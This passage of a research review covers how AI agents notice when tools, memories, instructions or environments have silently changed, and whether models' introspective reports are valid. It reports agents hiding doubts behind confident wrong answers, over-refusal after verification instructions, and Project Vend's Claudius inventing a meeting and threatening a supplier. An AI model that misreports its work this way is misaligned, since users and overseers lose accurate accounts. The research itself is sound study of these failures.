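| Agent received a warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Software withheld the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

The figures are the share of faulted runs that ended in a wrong answer. A warning barely helped the open models, even though their responses clearly reflected it. Their average stated confidence was 1.00 in fault-free runs and 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The agents still gave the number, so a user who read only that would not have seen their doubts.

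Agents gave far fewer wrong answers when they were allowed to say that the count could not be determined, although the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Agents that received a general caution but no check results got 73.3% of answers wrong. The agents needed both evidence of a fault and an acceptable alternative to giving a number, which fits the effect of the OK-or-FAILED line in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues.

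Withholding the count takes the decision away from the agent and prevents wrong answers mainly by producing no answer. When there were faults, the open models answered in 95.8% of runs that the count could not be determined, and their share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Accuracy in fault-free runs stayed at 84.9%. Dip and colleagues also tested the method on six new kinds of fault that they wrote after finalising it. It released wrong counts in 24.5% of cases, all involving faults that the check couldn't detect.

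Agents can also run such checks themselves. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to do so, wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average, but accuracy in fault-free runs fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to give a number.

### Tool results against the model's own knowledge

In the counting experiment, agents had no other source for the answer. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested cases in which the model could often have answered correctly without the tool. They gave 14 models false results from a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, or a program that did arithmetic. The false search results contained plausible mistakes, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one.

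The models repeated the false content in 68.0% of answers based on searches, 40.1% of those based on summaries and 35.5% of those based on calculations. They adopted the false search result for 56.4% of the questions they could answer correctly without a search. All 14 could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after being shown the altered results. Following a search result can be reasonable when a fact may have changed since training, but the first animal to orbit the Earth can't have changed.

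The models accepted less plausible content less often, but they still accepted 12.6% of search results that gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, and 24.5% of calculations that were wrong by a factor of between 2 and about 100. Newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, each adopted about half of the plausible false search results.

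Agents often called their tools more when the results were false, which suggests they suspected a problem. In some runs, an agent questioned the result and stated the correct value in its written reasoning, but gave the false value in its final answer without a warning. In the terms used for changed environments, these agents recognised the problem and sometimes diagnosed it, but didn't revise their answer.

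Yang and colleagues found that instructions to verify results reduced the use of false content with all three tools, with little loss of accuracy when results were correct. They measured whether the false value reached the answer, while Kraishan measured whether the agent remarked on it, so an instruction could improve one measure without improving the other. The models Yang and colleagues tested could also often check a result against their own knowledge, which is harder when the data exist only in a private system.

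The damage a false result does depends on the task. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave agents plausible false results on maths problems. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for a Claude Haiku model and to 81.5% for a Claude Sonnet model, with fewer than 30 corrupted trials each. *ToolGate* (2026) studied errors that image-analysis tools made on their own. Agents that had the right answer before such an error had a wrong one afterwards in 13.9% of cases (43 of 309). Real errors may be less persuasive than ones researchers write to fit the question.

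### Right answers with no mention of the error

An agent can also reach the right answer without ever mentioning that something was wrong. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (ICML 2026) took successful runs on questions that require several searches, replaced one important result with a false or irrelevant one, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across three models, the agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% of the judged runs, or almost two thirds of the correct ones, it did so without explicitly acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong.

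These agents did much better than those Yang and colleagues tested, probably because only one result was false. The agent could simply use the right fact if a later search supplied it. The models also differed. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%, depending on the type of false result. Agents often noticed missing or clearly irrelevant evidence, but they usually did not notice false evidence that was fluently written.

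The user gets a correct answer, but nobody learns that the source is unreliable. The next agent to rely on that source may not get a second result that corrects the error.

### Memories that are no longer true

A memory can be right when the agent stores it and become wrong later. *STALE*, the benchmark by Chao and colleagues, has 400 cases in which a later remark undercuts a memory. In one, a user mentions cycling to work and later mentions breaking a leg. The two remarks appear among many unrelated exchanges in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens.

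Each case has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old information still holds. The second assumes it does, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that depends on the new situation, such as a plan for this week's commute. The table shows the share of good responses from two models. In a direct conflict, both remarks concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In an indirect conflict, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the broken leg.

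| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct conflict | Gemini 3.1 Pro, indirect conflict | Qwen3.5-27B, direct conflict | Qwen3.5-27B, indirect conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old information still true? | 92% | 69% | 76% | 42% |
| Request that assumes it is true | 30% | 14% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 39% | 23% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any ordinary model, 55.2%. It nearly always recognised a direct conflict when asked about it, but went along with most requests that assumed the outdated information was still true. A direct question gives the model a hint that the memory may be out of date. Nobody provides that hint in ordinary use, so the other two rows are a better guide to whether an agent would notice for itself.

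A language model can still answer wrongly after its memory system retrieves the new information. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a system that stores and retrieves memories for a language model. When requests assumed the old information was true, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but 99.0% of the responses that had it were still wrong. The fault began earlier, when LightMem stored the new evidence. It often found the outdated entry but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update, so the old and new versions both stayed in memory.

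Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a memory system that checks whether old entries are still valid whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The score averaged more than 75% on requests with a false assumption, but was only 32% and 43% on ordinary requests, below Gemini 3.1 Pro. *TRACE* (2026), a later memory system, reached about 90% with a Gemini model on two of the three groups of indirect conflicts it was tested on, although its set-up differs too much for an exact comparison.

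Every case in *STALE* contains an outdated memory, so the scores don't measure how often a system would discard a memory that is still true.

### Outdated maps

Sun and Zhang (2026) measured both errors in *When Memory Lies*. Their agents had to cross a frozen lake, an eight-by-eight grid of safe ice and deadly holes. Each agent had a written memory of every square, but some squares had since changed. The agent could also see the whole current grid, as text or as a picture.

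When Sun and Zhang asked the models to compare each memory with the grid in text form, four of the six had average F1 scores above 0.88. When the models were given the grid as a picture, the results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 92.5% of the memories that called a new hole safe and 1.4% of those that correctly called a square safe. GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5% and 5.0% respectively, so its answers were unrelated to what the picture showed. It still explained them fluently and without expressing doubt.

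If 1 memory in 100 were wrong, about 40% of Claude's alarms would be right, compared with 2% using the figures from Kraishan's experiment. But Sun and Zhang told the models exactly what to compare and gave them the evidence, whereas an agent at work has to decide for itself which of its assumptions to check and what to check them against.

Agents that could identify outdated memories still acted on them. With 12 to 16 requested changes to the grid, GPT-4o died in 28.0% of attempts when it had no memory and in 74.4% when it had the outdated one, even though the current grid showed every hole. It typically walked into a hole early, after about eight steps. Removing the memories it had flagged as outdated lowered its death rate to 31.6%. Outdated memories had a smaller effect on newer models, raising the death rate from 30.0% to 49.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 8.0% to 12.0% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

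Better detection wouldn't have prevented most of the remaining deaths. When Sun and Zhang removed exactly the false memories, GPT-4o did no better than when it relied on its own flags. In every run where it stepped into a new hole, its check had an F1 score above 0.9, so it had probably flagged the false memory and died anyway.

### Outdated instructions

People's instructions also go out of date. Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, gave agents guides to tasks in simulated villages, kitchens and dungeons, then either put mistakes in the guides or changed the environments so that correct guides no longer fitted. All the tasks remained solvable.

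One guide, written in summer, told the agent to turn left after a cluster of green firs. In winter, the agent saw snow-covered firs in the right place but didn't recognise that the guide no longer fitted. It decided that these were different firs and walked on. In another run, the guide told the agent to harvest corn at the farm. The corn there wasn't ripe, and the agent recognised that the guide no longer fitted. It found corn in the store but wouldn't buy it, because the guide specified corn from the farm.

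GPT-4.1-mini's success rate in the village fell from 85% with an accurate guide to 65% when the environment had changed. In the dungeon, it fell from 70% to 42%, and to 12% when the guide contained false information, slightly worse than the 16% the model achieved with no guide. Human players succeeded in 44% of the dungeon tasks with false information, although only five people took part. All the models in this study are older, so current agents may do better.

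Fu and colleagues also tried telling agents that the guide might be flawed and showing them an example of how to recover. Success rose from 48% to 60% in a cooking task where ingredients were missing from storage, a problem that is easy to see. Success fell from 22% to 16% when the guide gave the wrong number of steps to walk. It also fell in the cooking task with an accurate guide, from 65% to 58%, because agents began to doubt correct instructions and made unnecessary detours.

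## Observations of agents at work: failure audits and incidents

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what to change, but agents at work also face changes that no researcher chose. For example, a road crew closes a lane, a database returns only part of its records, or a model is still in use a year after its training data end. Researchers can study such cases through failure audits, in which they read records of many failed runs and classify what went wrong, and through reports of single incidents. Both can reveal problems that no experimenter thought of.

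Neither failure audits nor incident reports can give a hit rate, because nobody counts the changes that agents handled well or missed without harm. Suppose one agent meets 1,000 changes and misses 100, while another meets 100 and misses them all. If a tenth of the missed changes cause harm, each agent produces ten incident reports, although their hit rates are 90% and 0%. False alarms are also missing from the record, since few people report an agent that wasted a minute on an unnecessary check.

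### Failures on long tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how agents fail as tasks get longer. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on benchmark tasks involving websites, the command line, databases and simulated robot arms. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed, and a language model assigned each failure to one of seven categories. The "environment" category accounted for 11.3% of the failures on websites and 17.3% of those at the command line.

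This category combines disturbances, such as a server that stops responding or a pop-up that covers the page, with an agent's failure to detect that its surroundings have changed, or that they haven't changed when it thinks they have. Wang and colleagues give no separate figure for these detection failures, which may also appear in other categories. For example, an agent that treats a failed command as successful fits both "environment" and "history error accumulation". So 17.3% is neither the share of detection failures nor an upper limit on it.

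The share also depends heavily on the model. Environment failures made up 32.5% of Claude's failures but only 1% or 2% (calculated from the published counts) of GPT-5-mini's. Most of GPT-5-mini's failures came from bad planning, and a run that fails for that reason may never reach the point where a change matters. Its lower share therefore doesn't mean it was better at noticing changes.

To check the labels, two experts independently classified the same 40 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

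κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the experts would have agreed on 30% of runs by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means they agreed on about 73%. The language model's agreement with one human annotator was higher, at 0.84, also on 40 runs. But only about 14% of all failures were environment failures, so a typical sample of 40 would contain about six, which is too few to establish how reliably anyone can identify them.

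The study's examples are weaker evidence than they first appear. In one, an agent tries to open a website, gets an error page and remarks that the server may not be running. It then repeats the step and gets the same error, so it seems to recognise the problem without changing its plan. The paper labels this example a raw trace, but according to its appendix, the researchers built their examples around known failure patterns and wrote some of the observations themselves. The paper also describes an agent that kept reorganising files after a cloud service had moved the folders. It presents the case first as an incident from a deployed system and later as a "conceptual illustration", so the case can't count as an observed one.

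### Agents that lose track of where they are

An agent's own actions can also make its assumptions false. If it moves to another directory and forgets, its next command will affect the wrong files. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors in 142 failed runs from five benchmarks, which covered airline bookings, shop orders, file management, customer records and medical records. The study located the first wrong step in each run and classified the error.

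In the file-management tasks, losing track of position caused 23% of GPT-4.1's failures, 29% of GPT-4.1 mini's and 10% of o3's. These percentages come from very few runs. GPT-4.1's 23% was three of its 13 failures. When the researchers changed the tools so that each move returned the new location and a list of its contents, those three failures fell to one.

Incomplete results were a bigger problem in the medical tasks. The tool for retrieving a patient's records returned only some of them by default, and agents often went on as if they had the full history. Failures to find all the necessary information made up at least 90% of the medical failures for each of the three models. Song and colleagues changed the tools to show agents more of what was available, for example by stating how many records existed and how many the agent had received. GPT-4.1's failures of this kind fell from ten to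 zero, although four tasks then failed because the agent reached its limit on text or turns. The agents could evidently use the information once the tools supplied it, but the improvement would probably be smaller on other tasks, because the researchers had designed the changes after studying these ones.

The audit leaves out errors that agents corrected before they affected the outcome. There could be many of these, since agents recovered unaided from about half of the website and desktop errors that Duan and colleagues studied.

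### Limits that never reach the user

Both of those audits used benchmark runs. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) used live services, though with test questions they had prepared rather than requests from working scientists. They audited ToolUniverse, a system that connects agents to scientific databases through wrappers, which are small programs that pass on a request and reformat the reply.

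An AI agent searched each database's documentation for likely gaps. A second agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, then answered questions that depended on the missing information. The questions didn't ask it to check whether the results were complete. Two of the study's researchers reviewed 198 test cases on 15 databases and confirmed a failure in 91 of them. Of these failures, 52 began in a database's programming interface and 25 in a wrapper. In one case, the interface to an archive of microscope data limited the number of results, and the agent presented the limited list as complete.

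The agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that a list might have been cut short. The researchers report this qualitatively, without a rate, and it agrees with the controlled experiments on silent faults. The audit deliberately tested suspected gaps, so its 91 failures out of 198 are not a failure rate for ordinary use.

In many of these failures, the agent also had nothing to notice. The wrapper for ClinVar, an archive of genetic variants, drops the field that shows which submissions contribute to a variant's overall classification, but the record the agent receives looks complete. Unless the agent already knows that the field exists, it can discover the omission only by checking the documentation or another source. Such a case should not count as a failure to notice, because the agent had no evidence that anything was missing.

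### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

A driverless car has to predict which lanes it can use, and a construction crew can make that prediction false overnight. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident that month, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were forming a blockade on Interstate 280.

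On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets and later recalled the software. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix.

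None of these accounts shows whether the cars registered the mismatch. Waymo said a car with the defect may "inadvertently enter and continue driving" in a closed lane, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. That description fits both a car that never recognised the closure and one that recognised it but gave it too little weight. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, wrote that the other car "couldn't recognize" the police blockade, but inferred this from how the car moved. Settling the question would require the cars' internal records of how and when they classified the cones or the patrol vehicles.

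Waymo had been more specific about 13 earlier cases in a filing to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs six times, and Waymo stated that they did not recognise the signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had wrongly put avoiding other hazards first "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. That wording leaves open whether any given car missed the closure altogether or detected the cones but treated something else as more urgent.

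A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merge. The passenger thought the merging lanes were the cause, and odd driving near a merge doesn't show that the car had recognised a closure.

Waymo began updating the software on June 16, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The update was meant to keep cars out of construction zones and, if a car entered one anyway, to detect that it was inside. The autumn incidents show that the update didn't prevent every entry, but it's unclear whether it raised the share of closures the cars detected, because Waymo hasn't published how many they encountered and avoided.

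A different Waymo recall gives better evidence that a car detected a problem and responded badly, because the company itself reported the detection and we don't have to infer it from the car's movements. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop in response to detecting" a flooded lane that might be impassable.

### A model that disputed the date

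A language model may assume that little time has passed since its training data ended, unless its input includes the current date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described on X trying Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release. The model's training data apparently ran only to 2024, and it denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles and other evidence, it accused him of trying to trick it and claimed that the material showed signs of being fake. Karpathy then realised that he had left the model's search tool switched off. Once the model could search, it accepted the date, expressed astonishment and apologised.

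Karpathy observed a change in what the model wrote. The model had recognised from the start that the evidence conflicted with its assumption, but it blamed the evidence. This is another form of the weakness of Bayesian updating. If the user might be forging documents, each new document fits that hypothesis about as well as it fits the truth, so more documents of the same kind barely help. Search results came from a source the user didn't control, which made forgery a much worse explanation.

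A model can write expressions of shock because they suit the conversation, so they are not evidence of an internal alarm. The case also doesn't show that search makes a model good at detecting false assumptions. A model that accepts whatever it finds will correct an outdated date, but it will also accept a wrong one. Yang and colleagues found that models often gave up correct answers when a search returned false ones. The case is also a single conversation, which became widely known because the model's replies were funny.

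### A shopkeeper with false beliefs about itself

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. On March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius became annoyed and threatened to find another supplier. It then claimed to have visited the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, to sign a contract.

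The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius responded with alarm about its identity and tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was April 1. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which the security team explained that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fools' joke. Claudius gave this explanation to employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

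Claudius therefore replaced one false belief with another, at least in its messages. It changed its behaviour without correctly diagnosing its error, though an evaluator who read only the shop's later messages would have counted this as a successful correction. Claudius may have noticed that its claims conflicted with what people told it, since it became alarmed after they objected, but those people had supplied the evidence. Anthropic wrote that it wasn't clear why the episode happened or how Claudius recovered.

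### Agents that stop or ask for help

When an agent stops at the right moment, there is usually no incident to report. One exception came on December 20, 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go on. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

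These cars evidently detected something unusual, because they sent requests about it. Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic signals and written a rule for them, so the case provides little evidence about changes nobody expected. People heard about the requests because of the stalled cars. Waymo didn't report how many requests the cars sent or how many were necessary, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

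An operator with the right records could measure both rates from ordinary work. Waymo said the Phoenix construction zones were planned in advance, so a list of such closures could be used to count changes independently of what the cars detected. Comparing that list with the cars' logs would show what share of closures they detected and how often they reported a closure on an open road.

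## Experiments that test the self-reports themselves

Gemini 3's expressions of surprise at the date were not evidence of an internal signal that something was wrong, and a calmer remark such as "this tool may be returning old records" may not be evidence of one either. To find out whether a report reflects a model's internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the report changes with it.

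### What a valid report requires

Suppose /workspace becomes read-only and the agent writes, "I can no longer save files here." A report like this is valid only if four conditions hold: the directory has changed, that change has altered the agent's hidden activations, the agent would not have made the statement without that alteration, and the agent's behaviour agrees with the statement, for example because it now saves its files elsewhere.

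A correct statement that the world model no longer fits doesn't show that the agent detected the mismatch and based its statement on that. The agent may only be writing what usually follows an error message, or it may be relying on a different internal signal, such as a reaction to unusual wording, that often accompanies a real change. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which accurate reports about an internal signal relied on other information that was correlated with it.

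How a report came about matters even to a user who only cares whether it is right. If the agent is responding to a cue that usually accompanies a mismatch between its model and reality, its report will be wrong when one occurs without the other. An agent that reacts to error messages will miss a fault that produces none, and one that reacts to odd wording will raise an alarm over a harmless change of format.

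*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets similar conditions for reports about internal states. A report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must be internal, so a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output doesn't qualify. The model must also represent that it is in that state. If researchers make a model more likely to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" without having recognised its own state. Lindsey's experiments test the first three conditions and give only indirect evidence for the last.

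### Concept injection

Concept injection changes a model's activations while leaving its text the same. To inject "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer when a Claude model received the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words. The difference, v, is a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, the experiment added the pattern to the model's activations h as it processed the question and wrote its answer:

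h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The prompt was identical in trials without an injection, so it could not reveal the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named it correctly. Otherwise, a model pushed into writing "bread" could have noticed the word in its own answer.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean". Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had affected its answer even though the model did not report it.

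These models had been told what kind of disturbance to expect. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. In only two of the 50 injection trials did the answer suggest that it had detected the injected concept. The open-ended question is closer to an agent's situation at work, since nobody tells the agent what may go wrong.

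Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model could use only traces left in its stored computations. The injection raised the average probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

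Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted activations at intermediate layers into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. The model therefore contained a much stronger signal than its answers showed. However, the explanatory document doesn't help every model. It reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

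Models can notice a disturbance without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" about three quarters of the time, and its wrong guesses showed no relation to the injected concept. Such confident wrong guesses could mislead a user.

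Training can greatly improve detection. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models on examples with and without injections. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts not in its training data and named 71.2% of them. The other six detected between 43.3% and 94.8%, and none of the seven raised a false alarm in trials without injections.

| Experiment | Model | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without one |
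|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, injection explained | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, with the concept named | 0 of 100 |
| Lindsey, "anything unusual?" | Claude Opus 4.1 | 42% | 20% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, no document | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, with document | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, best layer | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% of coherent answers | 0 of 30 |
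| Lederman and Mahowald, best layer | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% of coherent answers | 0 of 50 |
| Rivera and Africa, after fine-tuning | Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 0% |

Some models show no such ability. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. In the largest set of trials, which used two of these models, the models' answers had a pooled AUROC of about 0.5007, which is chance level. A probe detected the alteration in these two models with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer. Its stated confidence still distinguished altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647, which a monitor that reads only the yes or no would have missed.

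### A general push towards yes

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" before it answered. Without an injection, "no" led by 3.96, which means a 2% chance of "yes" if these are the only two answers. A strong injection at the first layer moved the scores 3.19 towards "yes", raising that chance to about 32%. If any move towards "yes" counts as detection, the model detected 97.3% of these injections.

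But the same injection moved the scores by 3.22 on absurd questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection was a general push towards answering yes.

The pattern is less clear in larger models. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions and found no increase in yes answers. In the 32-billion-parameter model, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. On questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift reached 25.8 points, and with some prompts it was larger than the shift on the question about injection. Lederman and Mahowald used absurd questions worded much like the real one. At one setting, Qwen3-235B agreed in 16.3%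 of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed more often to detect thoughts injected into itself, but with injections at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received one.

An easy factual question is a weak control for questions about a model's own state. The model is probably less certain about its own state, so a push could change those answers without changing its answer to the easy question.

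### Locating and comparing disturbances

Hahami and colleagues also designed tasks in which a push towards answering yes would not help. They showed the model ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into the activations for one of them, and asked which one it was. They used each of the ten positions in turn, so a preference for a particular number could not raise the average score. At the best setting, Llama 3.1 8B picked the right sentence 88% of the time, where chance is 10%. In another task, the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, and the researchers swapped the strengths to cancel any preference for one position. The model was right up to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. Both abilities disappeared when the concept was injected in later layers.

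Models can also detect disturbances that carry no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) set some activations to zero at random or added random noise. Given two sentences, all eight models identified the disturbed one with about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. The same disturbances barely affected the models' answers to easy questions about what the sentences said, so the models weren't simply choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question. When the models saw only one sentence and were asked whether it had been disturbed, their false alarm rates ranged up to 12.6%.

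So a model's answer can depend on its internal state, but it is less clear how much access to that state this requires. Rubin and colleagues ran a version in which the model had to identify which of nine sentences had been disturbed. They used OLMo 3, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Early in training, a probe could locate the disturbance with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. A probe could find the disturbed sentence well above chance even in untrained networks with random weights. The disturbance is easy to detect, so a model could learn to report it without being able to report anything else about its own computation.

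Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell an injection from an odd prompt in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In some trials, they injected nothing and instead told the model in the text that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as injections. Even when the models could also choose "the text was manipulated", they failed to separate injections from manipulated text. The reports may therefore reflect sensitivity to anything irregular.

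Such sensitivity could help an agent notice a misfit, since the agent needs some signal that something is unusual. But it would have the same weakness as prediction error in a game-playing agent that raises an alarm when it sees the back of a familiar door.

### How models produce these reports

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced parts of the mechanism in Gemma3-27B by changing its internal components one group at a time. They found components, which they call gates, that make the model answer "no" by default. An injection activates a very large number of other components, each responding weakly to certain kinds of disturbance, which together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into normal ones,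 the model claimed to detect an injection in up to 25.1% of the normal trials. Changing the gates changed the report in both directions, which is the kind of evidence that the third link in the chain needs.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division of labour in three smaller models. The models had to say which of ten words had received an injection, or answer "none". A small group of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, affects whether the model reports a disturbance. One or two heads in a later layer help select which word it names. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different word, the models most often named that word, although the effect was weaker in one model. A model can therefore correctly report a disturbance but name the wrong word because a separate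 component failed.

Models can detect more than their default "no" suggests. When Macar and colleagues added a trained pattern to Gemma's activations, the model detected concepts outside the training data about 75 percentage points more often, with no increase in false alarms. Training also affects how readily a model says yes. Gemma could tell whether there was an injection only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before that, the base version claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. However, Fornasiere and colleagues found that an OLMo model could already locate disturbances before preference training. They also found that this training made the model more reluctant to say yes when uncertain, but no less sensitive to disturbances. A low hit rate may therefore reflect caution about saying yes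 as much as a failure to detect the injection.

### From disturbed activations to a changed world

These experiments all validate reports about disturbed activations, which doesn't show that a model can reliably report a change in the world. In concept injection, the researcher disturbs the model's activations directly and leaves the text the same. When /workspace becomes read-only, the evidence arrives as text that the model processes in the ordinary way, and the agent has to compare it with what it expected in order to notice the misfit. Concept injection doesn't test this comparison. A stale record in the usual format may also disturb the activations very little.

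A model's failure to report altered activations also doesn't show that it would miss evidence against its world model. The models that Ferrara tested could not report such alterations, but they might still react correctly to a "permission denied" error.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as its own. It seems to have compared the word with an earlier internal state, which resembles comparing an outcome with an expectation. However, the outcome here was the model's own output, not the behaviour of a file system or a tool.

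A model trained to report one kind of disturbance may also fail to report another. Rivera and Africa trained their models on patterns computed in one way, then tested one model on patterns for the same concepts computed in other ways. It detected 89% of the familiar type but only 1% to 9% of three types that pointed in quite different directions, although all the patterns were equally strong. An agent trained to report missing files might likewise fail to report that a tool has returned old data.

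### A validation study for reports of misfit

A study of misfit reports could borrow its controls from these experiments. Ferrara's design is the closest template because it compares each report with those from unaltered trials, with those from trials with other disturbances of similar impact, and with an observer who sees only the text. None of the experiments described so far combines such controls with a secretly changed environment.

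Researchers would run each task in pairs, with both runs identical up to a chosen step, say step 12, when /workspace becomes read-only in one of them. They would also record when the agent first receives evidence of the change. An agent that doesn't try to save anything until step 20 can't reasonably report the problem before then, so the detection delay should be measured both from the change and from the first evidence of it. Some unchanged runs should contain harmless oddities, such as a slow download or a success message with new wording. An agent that reports these as often as real changes is reacting to anything unusual.

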